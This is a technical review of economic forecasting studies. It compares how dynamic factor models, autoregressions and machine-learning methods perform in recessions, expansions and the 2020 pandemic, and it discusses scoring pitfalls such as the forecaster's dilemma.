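Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared forecasts of US output growth that used only the data available at the time. Their models included simple ARs, vector autoregressions (in which each series depends on the past of several series) and a model built from economic theory. They also tested an AR that included the probability of recession from a dynamic factor model as an extra predictor. In that factor model, the economy switches between unobserved expansion and recession states, and the model infers the current state from the data.

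In a test of US GDP nowcasts from 1992 to 2010, reported in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2017), all the models made larger errors in recessions. Simple autoregressions (ARs) were the most accurate in expansions, while the most accurate model in recessions was an AR that included a factor model's recession probability. Only that model and the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters beat the benchmark AR in recessions by a statistically significant margin. The AR with the recession probability was nonlinear as well as factor-based, so its success doesn't show that a linear factor model would have done as well. The test also covered only two recessions.

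Siliverstovs ran a similar test on a longer period, 1985 to 2011, again with the data as they stood at the time. The model was a regression on twelve monthly indicators with shrunken coefficients and no factors. It nowcast GDP growth at the start of each month of the quarter and again just after the quarter ended. Once enough monthly data had come in, its errors were no larger in recessions than in expansions. But its advantage over simple benchmarks came almost entirely from recessions, especially the Great Recession. In expansions, an AR model or even the historical average was about as good.

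In the same study, a single model with all twelve indicators captured the depth of the Great Recession, whereas the average forecast from twelve single-indicator models severely underestimated it. This suggests that much of the gain in a downturn comes from using many series jointly in one model, as factor models also do.

### A test on 216 series

In *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability*, Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020) checked whether the pattern holds beyond GDP. They forecast 216 quarterly series from FRED-QD at horizons of one, two and four quarters, from 1985 to mid-2018. They call their main model a dynamic factor model, but it is a factor-augmented regression with five principal components and four past values of the target. The benchmark is the same regression without the factors. Both models use an expanding estimation window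 that initially covers 1960 to 1984.

They define recessions by NBER dates, with one change. Growth over a whole year reaches its low point later than quarterly growth does, so for forecasts $h$ quarters ahead they extend each recession by $h-1$ quarters. The table shows how the relative RMSEs are spread across the 216 series. A quarter of the series have a ratio below the first figure, half are below the median, and a quarter are above the last ratio:

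| Horizon | Phase | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Series with a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | Expansions | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 39% |
| 1 quarter | Recessions | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 62% |
| 2 quarters | Expansions | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 25% |
| 2 quarters | Recessions | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 63% |
| 4 quarters | Expansions | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 25% |
| 4 quarters | Recessions | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 69% |

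In recessions, the factors reduced the error for a typical series by only 5% to 9%, but for a quarter of the series they reduced it by at least 20%. In expansions they made most forecasts slightly worse, and the losses grew with the horizon. Over the whole period the median ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01 at every horizon, which alone would suggest that the factors make no difference.

The whole-period ratio flattered the factor model's performance in expansions, and understated it in recessions, for 67% of the series at one quarter, 73% at two and 81% at four. The results for three widely followed targets show how large the distortion can be. These are RMSEs relative to the AR:

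| Target | Horizon | Expansions | Recessions | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 quarter | 1.17 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| GDP | 2 quarters | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| GDP | 4 quarters | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment | 1 quarter | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Unemployment | 2 quarters | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Unemployment | 4 quarters | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Consumer prices | 1 quarter | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
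| Consumer prices | 2 quarters | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| Consumer prices | 4 quarters | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

A year ahead, the factor model's overall error for GDP was 9% smaller than the AR's, but in expansions it was 23% larger. The formula above implies that recessions account for about 73% of the AR's squared error, although they cover only roughly 18% of the quarters on this extended definition. The case for factors is strongest for unemployment, where they halved the error in recessions at the shortest horizon and raised it only slightly in expansions. For consumer prices, factors never reduced the error, and they raised it most in recessions.

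The other series divide in much the same way. Factors usually improved forecasts of the national accounts, industrial production, employment and inventories. They did moderately or poorly for housing, prices, household balance sheets and share prices, and they made exchange-rate forecasts worse in both phases. About 45% of all the series gained from factors only in recessions, 20% gained in both phases and 30% lost in both. For roughly half of the price series, the two models performed about equally well most of the time. The factor model lost on these series because of a few very bad quarters, so a few observations can dominate a bad result as well as a good one.

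Siliverstovs and Wochner also tested whether the factors improved the forecasts significantly. At the 5% level, they did so for 38% of the series in recessions at one quarter and 48% at four quarters, compared with 29% and 20% in expansions. These tests use a more lenient threshold than the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test because the factor model contains the AR model. If the factors were useless, estimating their coefficients would make the factor model's forecasts slightly worse than the AR's, so even a tie is some evidence that the factors contain information. For consumer prices one quarter ahead in expansions, the factor model passed at the 10% level even though its error was 0.04% larger than the AR's, so a forecaster would have gained nothing by choosing it over the AR.

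The main pattern held under many changes to the test, including unadjusted NBER dates, rolling windows, one or ten factors, and a start in 1980, which added two recessions. It also held against a tougher benchmark that averages many regressions, each with one outside predictor. However, the data came from a single edition of FRED-QD instead of the vintages that a forecaster would have had. The researchers also replaced extreme values, including some in the targets. This affected fewer than 0.25% of observations, but extreme values are probably more common in crises, so the test may leave out some of the hardest quarters.

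The method of estimation also accounts for part of the loss in expansions. Ordinary least squares ignores the correlation between overlapping year-ahead errors. An estimator that uses this correlation lowered the factor model's relative RMSE for GDP a year ahead from 1.23 to 1.07 in expansions and raised it slightly in recessions, from 0.76 to 0.78. Some of the improvement in expansions may be due to a weaker AR benchmark, since the new estimator changed the benchmark too. But it also made the factor model itself more accurate in expansions for 59% of all the series.

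### The rival in calm periods

Given these results, comparisons between factor models and machine learning need to include the AR. A neural network that beats a factor model in an expansion may only have caught up with the AR. This fits the earlier results for industrial production, where the kernel method beat the linear factor model in expansions but was only about level with the AR. A study of calm periods that leaves out the AR could therefore attribute the network's advantage to nonlinear relationships when it came from ignoring noisy predictors.

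A forecaster can get some of the same protection by using fewer factors. In the test by Siliverstovs and Wochner, the one-factor model was more accurate in expansions than the five-factor model for almost all the series. Estimation error probably explains this, since in an ordinary year the factors move little and contain too little information about the target to offset the error from estimating extra coefficients.

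One exception is private investment (which includes housing), where factors reduced the one-quarter-ahead error in expansions by 6%. Forni and colleagues also found that their more general factor model beat the AR for both industrial production and inflation between 1985 and 2007, at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. This was the calmest part of their sample, so the result shows that factors can help outside a major crisis. It doesn't directly contradict the finding about expansions, though, because the period included the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001.

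### Factors with changing volatility

The size of economic shocks also changes over time, and the basic factor model ignores this. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, tested a model that allows for it on 20 quarterly US series:

$$y_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{4} B_\ell\, y_{t-\ell} + \Lambda F_t + S_t\beta + S_t\varepsilon_t$$

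The first term links each series to the last four quarters of all 20 series, and the second adds three factors. $S_t$ contains the current standard deviation of each series' own shocks, and $\varepsilon_t$ contains those shocks rescaled to have variance 1. Because $S_t$ changes over time, a large movement can affect the coefficient estimates less in a volatile quarter than in a calm one. The term $S_t\beta$ also lets volatility affect the forecast. The estimates of $\beta$ were clearly negative for GDP, industrial production and five other measures of activity, so higher volatility lowers their predicted values.

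The benchmark was a large vector autoregression with the same 20 series and changing volatility, but no factors. This is a much stronger competitor than an AR, since it already uses information from other series. The forecasts start in 2000, and the study scores 2008–2009 and 2020–2021 separately from all other quarters, which it calls normal. The table converts its results for the fullest version of the model, one quarter ahead, into relative RMSEs:

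| Target | Normal times | 2008–2009 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Consumer prices | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Five-year Treasury rate minus federal funds rate | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The factors helped most with interest rates in the two crises, and also helped with consumer prices in 2020–2021. But the GDP forecasts were worse than the benchmark's in both crises and slightly better in normal times, the reverse of what Siliverstovs and Wochner found. In their summary, Hiraki and colleagues describe clear advantages in both downturns, which is true of interest rates, and of consumption and housing starts in 2008–2009, but not of GDP or unemployment. The model beat the benchmark on 14 of the 20 series in normal times, 14 in 2008–2009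 and nine in 2020–2021.

The different benchmarks may explain the reversal. If an AR misses a recession because it uses only the target's own past values, any model that also uses orders, employment and interest rates should forecast better. A large vector autoregression already includes that information, so factors have less to add. The gains in recessions that earlier studies reported may therefore reflect the value of using many series, whether or not the forecaster condenses them into factors.

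The factors' own dynamics also affected accuracy. In 2008–2009, the GDP error was 48% larger than the benchmark's for a version whose factors did not carry over from one quarter to the next, and 7% larger for the version with persistent factors. In 2020–2021, the version without persistence did better, with a GDP error 3% smaller than the benchmark's. However, each crisis window contains only eight quarters, and a few extreme quarters dominate the pandemic window.

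### How recession scores can reward pessimism

Scoring recessions separately has the serious weakness that it makes a forecaster who always predicts a downturn look good. The NBER identifies a recession by a broad decline in output, income, employment and sales, so selecting recession quarters mostly means selecting quarters in which these series were weak.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate this with a simulation. The target has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster can predict one-third of that variance. They compare the best possible forecast with one that is always 0 and one that deliberately adds 2.5 to the best forecast. These are mean squared errors:

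| Forecast | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerated forecast is very inaccurate overall but beats the best forecast when only extreme outcomes are scored. An extreme outcome usually combines a predictable part with a large surprise, and a good forecast contains only the predictable part. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the best forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the exaggerated one averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The problem disappears when the target is highly predictable, because surprises are then small, but GDP growth a year ahead is not highly predictable.

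The opening example shows how this could affect a test of recession forecasts. Suppose the AR's forecast is too high by 4 percentage points in every recession quarter, and its errors in expansions average zero. A pessimist subtracts 0.84 points from each of the AR's forecasts. The mean squared error in recessions falls from 16 to 10, which equals the factor model's score, although the pessimist has added no information about the economy. In expansions it rises from 1 to 1.70, which leaves the pessimist and the AR tied over the whole period.

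A good recession score is therefore much more convincing if the model also does well in expansions or over the whole period. In the 2020 test, factors improved the unemployment forecasts one quarter ahead in both phases, which could hardly result from more pessimistic forecasts alone. The GDP result at the same horizon is much less convincing. The factor model's error was 23% smaller than the AR's in recessions, 17% larger in expansions and 2% larger overall, and more pessimistic forecasts could produce a similar pattern. A year ahead, the overall improvement of 9% is stronger evidence for factors, though part of it could come from correcting AR forecasts that were too optimistic on average.

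Reporting both phases reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that grouping forecasts by outcome makes the evaluation biased even if the researcher keeps every group. It also points out that this gives a forecaster who expects attention only after a crisis an incentive to exaggerate the risk, since nobody checks the false alarms. In economic data, even an ideal forecast will tend to look too optimistic in the recession group and too pessimistic in the expansion group.

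The small number of recessions makes the scores even less certain. The 14 recession quarters between 1985 and 2011 come from only three episodes, and seven of those quarters belong to the Great Recession. In the opening example, the AR's average squared error in recessions could be 16 because it was 28 in the Great Recession and 4 in the other two episodes. If the factor model's average squared errors were 16 and 4, its overall average would be 10. The factor model would then have helped in only one recession, but the table would not show this.

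### Scoring forecasts without hindsight

A forecaster also can't use the NBER dates to switch models in time, because the NBER can announce turning points up to four quarters late (Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2025, *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*). Its announcement of 1 December 2008, listed in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), dated the start of the Great Recession to a year earlier.

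Kotchoni and Stevanovic replace the dates with a probability. First, they estimate the chance of a recession $h$ quarters ahead from the term spread, using a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Then they add that probability to an AR for GDP growth:

$$y_{t+h} = \rho_0 + \rho_1 y_t + \delta P_{t,h} + e_{t+h}$$

If $\delta$ is −4, a rise in the probability $P_{t,h}$ from 10% to 60% lowers the growth forecast by 2 points. In a real-time test from 1981 to 2016, this model beat the plain AR overall and especially in recessions, with the largest gains a year ahead. In recessions it was up to 30% more accurate than the best nonlinear competitor. It also beat a model that used the term spread linearly, but that advantage was smaller in recessions. Much of the improvement in recessions thus seems to have come from including the spread at all, rather than from using it nonlinearly.

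The same kind of probability can improve the scoring. A researcher could compare models over all the quarters for which the estimated risk of recession was above, say, 30% when the forecast was made. This group would include false alarms as well as recessions, so a model that always predicted a recession would be marked down when none came. Lerch and colleagues explain that sorting by the forecast is safe, unlike sorting by the outcome, because a good forecast should be right on average within each group.

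For forecasts that give a whole range of probabilities, they recommend scoring every quarter but putting more weight on the outcomes of interest:

$$\int w(z)\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that growth will be at or below $z$, and the indicator is 1 if growth turned out to be at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. To focus on slumps, the researcher sets $w(z)$ to 1 for growth rates below some threshold and 0 above it. The formula then adds up the errors in $F(z)$ only for growth rates below that threshold.

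For example, forecasts can be scored only on the probability they give to growth at or below zero. A pessimist who always says 60% has a penalty of 0.16 when that happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 10% has penalties of 0.81 and 0.01. Over 14 bad quarters and 120 good ones, the pessimist's total is 45.4 and the other forecaster's is 12.5. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores of this kind ranked the best possible forecast first again. In their other simulations, however, tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at detecting a real difference between forecasts than tests that used ordinary scores, so weighting can make the comparison fairer but can't make up for having few recessions to study.

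Other methods estimate from the data when relative accuracy changes. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, model the difference between two forecasts' losses as a function of an observed economic variable. The average difference can change when, for example, financial stress crosses a threshold, which the test estimates. If the variable was available when the forecast was made, the result can also help a forecaster choose between the models. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) extends the model confidence set to find the group of best methods within a given regime, though its application is to finance.

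The fluctuation test needs no such variable. The researcher takes the difference between two models' squared errors at each date, divides it by its estimated standard deviation and averages it over a moving window. If this average leaves a band around zero, one model is significantly better at some point. Forni and colleagues applied the test with a 61-month window. During the Great Recession, the two simpler factor models were significantly better than the AR at forecasting industrial production, and their more general model was significantly worse. For inflation, the accuracy of all three factor models fell relative to the AR during the crisis. In many cases, relative accuracy began to return to its earlier pattern when the crisis ended.

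With a window of about five years, the test detects lasting changes more easily than brief ones. The Great Recession lasted 18 months, so most months in any window that included it fell outside the recession, and a shorter recession would be even harder to detect. A shorter window would follow events more closely, but each average would use fewer forecasts.

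## Growth forecasts through the pandemic

In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 32.9%, according to the first official estimate, and in the third quarter it grew at a rate of 33.1%. Later revisions reduced the fall to about 28%. Between 1959, when the standard US data sets begin, and 2019, the worst quarter was the fourth quarter of 2008, at −8.5%, and the best was the second quarter of 1978, at about 16%. Many of the contests described so far end before 2020 or leave these two pandemic quarters out of their averages, so they can't show how a method behaves when the economy moves far outside the range of the method's training data.

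### The limit of a forest and the risk of a line

The forecast of a random forest is a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

A past quarter gets more weight if many trees put it in the same group as the current quarter. The predictors affect only the weights on past outcomes, so the forecast cannot fall below the lowest of those outcomes, which is −8.5% for US growth since 1959.

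In practice the lowest possible forecast is higher, because each group usually contains several quarters, whose growth rates are averaged. The three worst quarters were the last of 2008 (−8.5%), the second of 1980 (−8.0%) and the first of 1982 (−6.1%), which average −7.5%. A forest with at least three quarters in each group that correctly classed the spring of 2020 as the worst quarter on record would have forecast a fall of roughly 7.5% and missed by 25 percentage points. It would also have missed the rebound, because growth of 33% was about twice the previous maximum. Boosted trees can forecast slightly beyond the range of past growth, because their successive corrections can overshoot, but their forecasts also stop changing once the predictors move outside the range of the data.

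Once the crash enters the training data, the forest has the opposite problem. A group containing −32.9%, −8.5% and −8.0% averages −16.5%. If a later recession resembled 2008, a tree with this group would forecast a fall about twice as deep as the one in 2008.

A linear model sets no lower limit on its forecasts, but the slope it learned in ordinary times may not hold in a crisis. US employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April 2020, about 25 times the roughly 0.8 million they cut in the worst month of the Great Recession. GDP growth in the last quarter of 2008 was about 11 points below its average. Multiplying that shortfall by 25 would have given a forecast of around −270% growth, which is impossible because GDP cannot shrink by more than 100%. The actual shortfall in the second quarter of 2020 was only about 36 points, partly because employers began rehiring in May.

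Real nowcasts also overshot, though by much less. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow combines a factor with linear equations for the components of GDP. On 1 June 2020, its estimate of second-quarter growth was −52.8%, about 20 points too low. By the end of July, with most of the quarter's data available, the estimate had risen to −32.1%, less than a point from the first official estimate.

Other nonlinear methods fall between these extremes. A neural network with piecewise-linear units extrapolates linearly beyond its training data, with a slope that depends on the few observations near the edge. Kernel ridge regression has no strict limit on its forecasts either, but they move back toward a constant when conditions are unlike those in the training data.

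### Twelve UK targets in 2020

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, tested these differences on UK data. They used 112 monthly UK series and 19 US ones to forecast 12 monthly targets one, two and three months ahead. The targets included hours worked, employment, industrial production and retail trade, but not GDP. The data start in 1998 and the forecasts in January 2008, so the first forecasts used only ten years of data. The test ends between September and November 2020, depending on the target.

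The researchers compared 19 models with an AR, using an expanding window and re-estimating every model each month. Besides ordinary random forests, they included four forests with a small linear regression in every group instead of a plain average:

$$y_t = \tilde X_t\,\beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

Here $\tilde X_t$ contains a few predictors, such as the target's last two values, and the forest $\mathcal{F}$ sets their coefficients $\beta_t$ according to the state of the economy, $S_t$. The coefficients stay close to past estimates, but the forecast can go beyond past outcomes because the predictors can move outside their past range. For example, if hours fell by a record amount last month, a coefficient of 0.5 adds half of that fall to the forecast.

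For the six targets that measure jobs, hours, production and retail trade, the study's table of pandemic results repeats its table for 2011 to 2020 figure for figure. The following table therefore covers the longer period. It converts the ratios for five of these targets, one month ahead, into RMSEs relative to the AR:

| Method | Hours worked | Employment | Unemployment rate | Industrial production | Retail trade |
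|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in the level | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Factor-augmented regression | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| Ridge | 1.31 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Kernel ridge regression on factors | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Neural network | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Forest with a linear part: two past values | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
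| Forest with a linear part: two past values and four factors | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.38 |

For hours worked, the longer period makes little difference. Comparing the study's overlapping periods suggests that the pandemic months account for more than 90% of the AR's squared error since 2011.

The forecasts of hours give the clearest evidence for including a linear part. Hours fell and recovered on a scale unseen in the training data, and only the four forests with linear parts beat the AR one month ahead, by 12% to 17%. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute this to the forests responding to the first shock sooner than the AR. The neural network could also extrapolate but barely responded to the shock, and the researchers suspect this was because it lacked an explicit linear part to carry the fall forward.

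The limit on how extreme an ordinary forest's forecasts can be is sometimes an advantage, as in forecasting employment during the pandemic. The government paid most of the wages of furloughed workers, who still counted as employed, so employment hardly fell as output collapsed. Linear models forecast large job losses that didn't happen. Before the pandemic, the best forecasts of unemployment three months ahead had come from a ridge regression that also used moving averages of the predictors. Its RMSE was 25% below the AR's for 2008 to 2019, but 61% above it for 2011 to 2020. A random forest with the same moving averages was 8% better than the AR over the later period, perhaps because it couldn't forecast anything too extreme.

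Adding a linear part also helped less broadly than the results for hours suggest. For industrial production and retail trade, the two forests with linear parts in the table did much worse than the AR one month ahead, and a forecast of no change in the level beat both. Even for hours, the version with four factors had an RMSE 61% above the AR's three months ahead, while the no-change forecast's RMSE was 5% below the AR's.

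Kernel ridge regression scored almost exactly the same as the no-change forecast for hours, production and retail trade, probably because its forecasts had drifted back to a constant near zero. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list it among the better methods for real activity, but for these three variables it may have done well by predicting almost no change.

The models failed worst on the housing component of the retail price index, for which the study reports separate pandemic figures. One month ahead, the RMSE was 4.4 times the AR's for the factor-augmented regression, 7.7 times for ridge and 3.1 times for the random forest. The training data contained only one recession, that of 2008–09, when activity and housing costs fell together, so most models forecast another fall in housing costs. Whether adding a linear part to the forest helped depended on the predictors in it. A forest whose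 linear part used six past values of the target had an RMSE 27% below the AR's, but one whose linear part included two factors had an RMSE ten times the AR's, because the collapse in activity fed through the factors into the forecast.

For producer prices, ordinary trees were enough. In the pandemic months, a random forest that used moving averages of oil prices, and so reacted less to a single month's swing, had an RMSE 26% below the AR's. The plain forest's RMSE was only 5% below.

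So the ability to extrapolate helped when the target left its past range, and hurt when a policy or a different kind of recession had broken the link between the target and the predictors. A forecaster in April 2020 would have had to know which case applied. The evidence is also thin, because the study makes 684 comparisons with the AR (19 models, 12 targets and three horizons) and the pandemic part of each rests on nine to eleven months. None of the gains for hours was statistically significant.

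### How a few months can change the factors

Extreme months also damage a model after they have passed, because they enter every later estimate. Take two series that have no correlation over the 732 months from 1959 to 2019, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In April 2020, both fall by 20 standard deviations. Their correlation over the whole sample is now

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{732 + 400} = 0.35$$

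One month out of 733 created this correlation. Principal components depend entirely on such correlations, so they may now include a "factor" that describes little more than the spring of 2020. The month also raises each series' standard deviation by 24%, so the usual rescaling makes every ordinary movement look about a fifth smaller than before.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues re-applied one of the Bai–Ng criteria as their sample of UK data grew. It selected two factors until 2015 and four until 2020, then seven, nine and eight during the pandemic. They suggest that the additional factors capture features specific to the period. If so, a forecaster who follows the criterion has to estimate several extra coefficients from a handful of unusual months.

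Loadings can shift just as much. Suppose that employment normally moves one-for-one with the activity factor, but that in one month the factor falls by 20 and employment, thanks to furloughs, by only 5. The estimated loading over the whole sample becomes

$$\frac{732 + 20 \times 5}{732 + 400} = 0.73$$

The model now expects employment to respond 27% less than it used to in every ordinary month as well.

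The pandemic quarters can also distort the estimated law of motion. For example, a series might have sixty years of quarterly growth with a mean of 3%, a standard deviation of 3.3 points and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.3, roughly like US GDP, followed by growth of about −5%, −33%, 33% and 4% in the four quarters of 2020. Adding those four quarters to the previous 240 would lower the estimated coefficient from 0.3 to almost zero, because the 33% fall came just before a 33% rise. The model would then forecast with almost no momentum in growth.

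### Repairs to factor models

The simplest fix is to leave the worst months out of the estimation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues mention that Schorfheide and Song did this in 2020 with a vector autoregression for monthly and quarterly data, because the pandemic observations substantially altered its forecasts. This preserves the pre-pandemic coefficients, but a forecaster still has to decide which months are abnormal and when to stop excluding them. It also removes the evidence that such shocks can happen, so the model's range of likely outcomes is too narrow.

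A less drastic option is to keep the months but give them less weight. Suppose the usual equation becomes

$$y_t = x_t\beta + s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $s_t$ is 1 in normal times and larger when shocks are unusually big. Dividing both sides by $s_t$ makes the noise equally large in every month, which means that a month with $s_t = 20$ counts only 1/400 as much as an ordinary one in estimating $\beta$. Lenza and Primiceri (2022) use this idea for vector autoregressions. They estimate separate values of $s_t$ for March, April and May 2020, then let it decline gradually. Models with changing volatility estimate $s_t$ for every date, so the forecaster doesn't need to pick the months in advance.

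Fat-tailed errors work one observation at a time. If the noise follows a Student $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, an observation $z$ standard deviations from its prediction has a weight of

$$w = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}$$

With $\nu = 5$, the weight is 1 at one standard deviation, 0.43 at three and 0.015 at twenty. This downweighting works well when a strike or a data error affects one series. But in April 2020 dozens of indicators collapsed together, and a model that treated each collapse as a separate outlier would have given almost no weight to the most important data of the year. The model must therefore allow for unusually large shocks to the factors as well as to individual series.

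The revised New York Fed nowcast combines several of these repairs. The bank suspended the original version in September 2021, saying that pandemic uncertainty and volatile data posed challenges for the model, and launched the revised version two years later. Almuzara and colleagues describe the new model, which allows for changing volatility and outliers and includes a pandemic factor alongside the global one.

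A simplified version with one indicator shows how changing volatility affects an update. Let the loading be 1, and let the factor's shock and the indicator's noise both have variance 1. The indicator comes in 20 below its prediction:

| Model's view of the month | Variance of factor shock | Variance of noise | Weight on the news | Change in the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −10.0 |
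| Unusual shock to the economy | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | −19.8 |
| Unusual noise in the indicator | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | −0.2 |

The model can distinguish the last two cases because it uses 35 indicators rather than one. If only one series collapses, the model raises the variance of that series' noise, and if most collapse together, it raises the variance of the factor's shock.

In 2020, sectors closed and reopened in an order unlike that of a normal recession. The pandemic factor can absorb these movements, which would otherwise change the loadings on the global factor. But the staff could only add it once they knew there had been a pandemic. Their published averages also leave out the second and third quarters of 2020, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether the new model would have done better that spring.

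Allowing volatility to change over time protects a model's coefficients from distortion by extreme observations, but it doesn't help the model predict a shock. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cite US studies in which vector autoregressions with changing volatility tracked the fall in activity poorly. In the 2026 comparison of normal and crisis periods, adding factors to such a model made its GDP forecasts 6% less accurate in 2020–2021.

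Faster data can help more at the onset of a crisis. At the end of March 2020, most monthly indicators still covered February, so no method could have detected a lockdown from them. Weekly claims for unemployment benefit gave a much earlier signal. On 26 March the US government reported 3.3 million new claims for the week to 21 March, nearly five times the previous record. The April payroll figures came out six weeks later. In his review, Attolico likewise credits mobility data and other high-frequency indicators with allowing forecasters to track the shock almost as it happened.

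Phone-based mobility measures had almost no history before 2020, so forecasters couldn't estimate their loadings from earlier recessions. Jobless claims go back to the 1960s, but they reached five times the old record, so models that used them still had to extrapolate beyond the data they were estimated on.

### Attolico's general claim and his results for Singapore

In his review, Attolico predicts that well-calibrated dynamic factor models compete closely with machine learning in calm periods. In turbulent periods, he expects boosted trees and neural networks with memory to tend to keep their predictive signal for longer, provided that the forecaster controls their complexity. He cites no study there for either claim. Elsewhere he warns that tree methods can overfit rare episodes and get worse during shocks, and that networks may lose their gains in a crisis.

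*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a doctoral thesis, nowcasts Singapore's quarterly GDP growth from the first quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2023, using 63 predictors and data from 1990. It expands the data window each quarter and chooses the settings using the 12 quarters before each nowcast. The published sub-period averages imply 12 quarters before the pandemic, four during it and ten after it, which matches 2017–2019, 2020, and 2021 to mid-2023.

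The table shows RMSEs in percentage points of quarterly growth. The figures for the machine-learning methods are square roots of the published mean squared errors, because a few of the printed RMSEs don't match them. Those for the two benchmarks follow from the published ratios:

| Method | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR with three lags | 1.88 | 7.7 | 1.96 | 3.5 |
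| Factor benchmark | 1.24 | 9.1 | 2.67 | 4.0 |
| Ridge | 0.81 | 1.9 | 1.80 | 1.4 |
| Elastic net | 0.77 | 1.9 | 1.48 | 1.3 |
| Lasso | 0.63 | 5.1 | 1.43 | 2.2 |
| Principal component regression | 0.91 | 1.0 | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 5.8 | 1.90 | 2.7 |
| Boosted trees | 0.86 | 6.0 | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| Standard neural network | 0.88 | 6.5 | 1.76 | 2.8 |
| Network with a memory | 0.64 | 5.5 | 1.30 | 2.3 |

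The factor benchmark was 34% more accurate than the AR before the pandemic, 18% less accurate during it and 36% less accurate afterwards. Taken alone, this comparison would suggest that factors help in calm periods and fail in a crisis, the opposite of what Siliverstovs and Wochner found for US GDP.

The other rows don't fit the review's prediction very well. Before the pandemic, every machine-learning method beat the factor benchmark, by 21% to 49%. In 2020, the boosted trees' error was seven times as large as before, and the error of the network with a memory was nearly nine times as large. The errors of ridge and elastic net were about 2.4 times as large. Trees and networks still beat the factor benchmark in 2020, but this only weakly supports the prediction, because in the calm years the boosted trees' percentage lead had been about as large and the lead of the network with a memory had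 been larger.

The forest's uncertainty estimates also lagged behind events. In 2020, its 95% prediction intervals averaged only 2.2 points wide, although its RMSE was 5.8. They widened to 5.6 points in the following period, when its RMSE had fallen to 1.9. Resampling past data can't produce a wide interval for an event unlike anything in those data, and once the data include the event, later intervals can be too wide.

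The factor benchmark's poor results are weak evidence about factor models in general, because the benchmark is what Attolico calls a "light" dynamic factor model. It extracts principal components, regresses growth on them and models the remaining errors as an autoregressive process. It has no Kalman filter, because he had already converted all the data to complete quarterly series. It therefore can't update its estimate as figures arrive within the quarter, as central banks' factor models can.

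The factor benchmark's advantage over the AR in calm periods may also come partly from its seasonal dummy variables rather than its factors. The AR equation has only a constant and three past values. If the growth figures still contained seasonal swings, as the use of these dummies suggests, the dummies alone could have improved the nowcasts.

The contrast is even sharper for principal component regression, which had an RMSE of 1.0 in 2020, compared with 9.1 for the factor benchmark. Like the benchmark, it starts from principal components of the predictors, and it then applies a ridge penalty. Because both methods are linear and built on components, the gap must come from other choices, perhaps the number of components or the way each model used the latest data, rather than from a general weakness of factors in a crisis.

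A more basic concern is that the predictors include the three components that add up to GDP measured by income: employee compensation, gross operating surplus (roughly, profits) and taxes less subsidies. They also include unit labour costs, which are compensation divided by output. The growth of compensation minus the growth of unit labour costs is therefore close to the growth of output, which the models are trying to nowcast. Before the pandemic, lasso gave its two largest coefficients to compensation (+3.10) and unit labour costs (−3.08).

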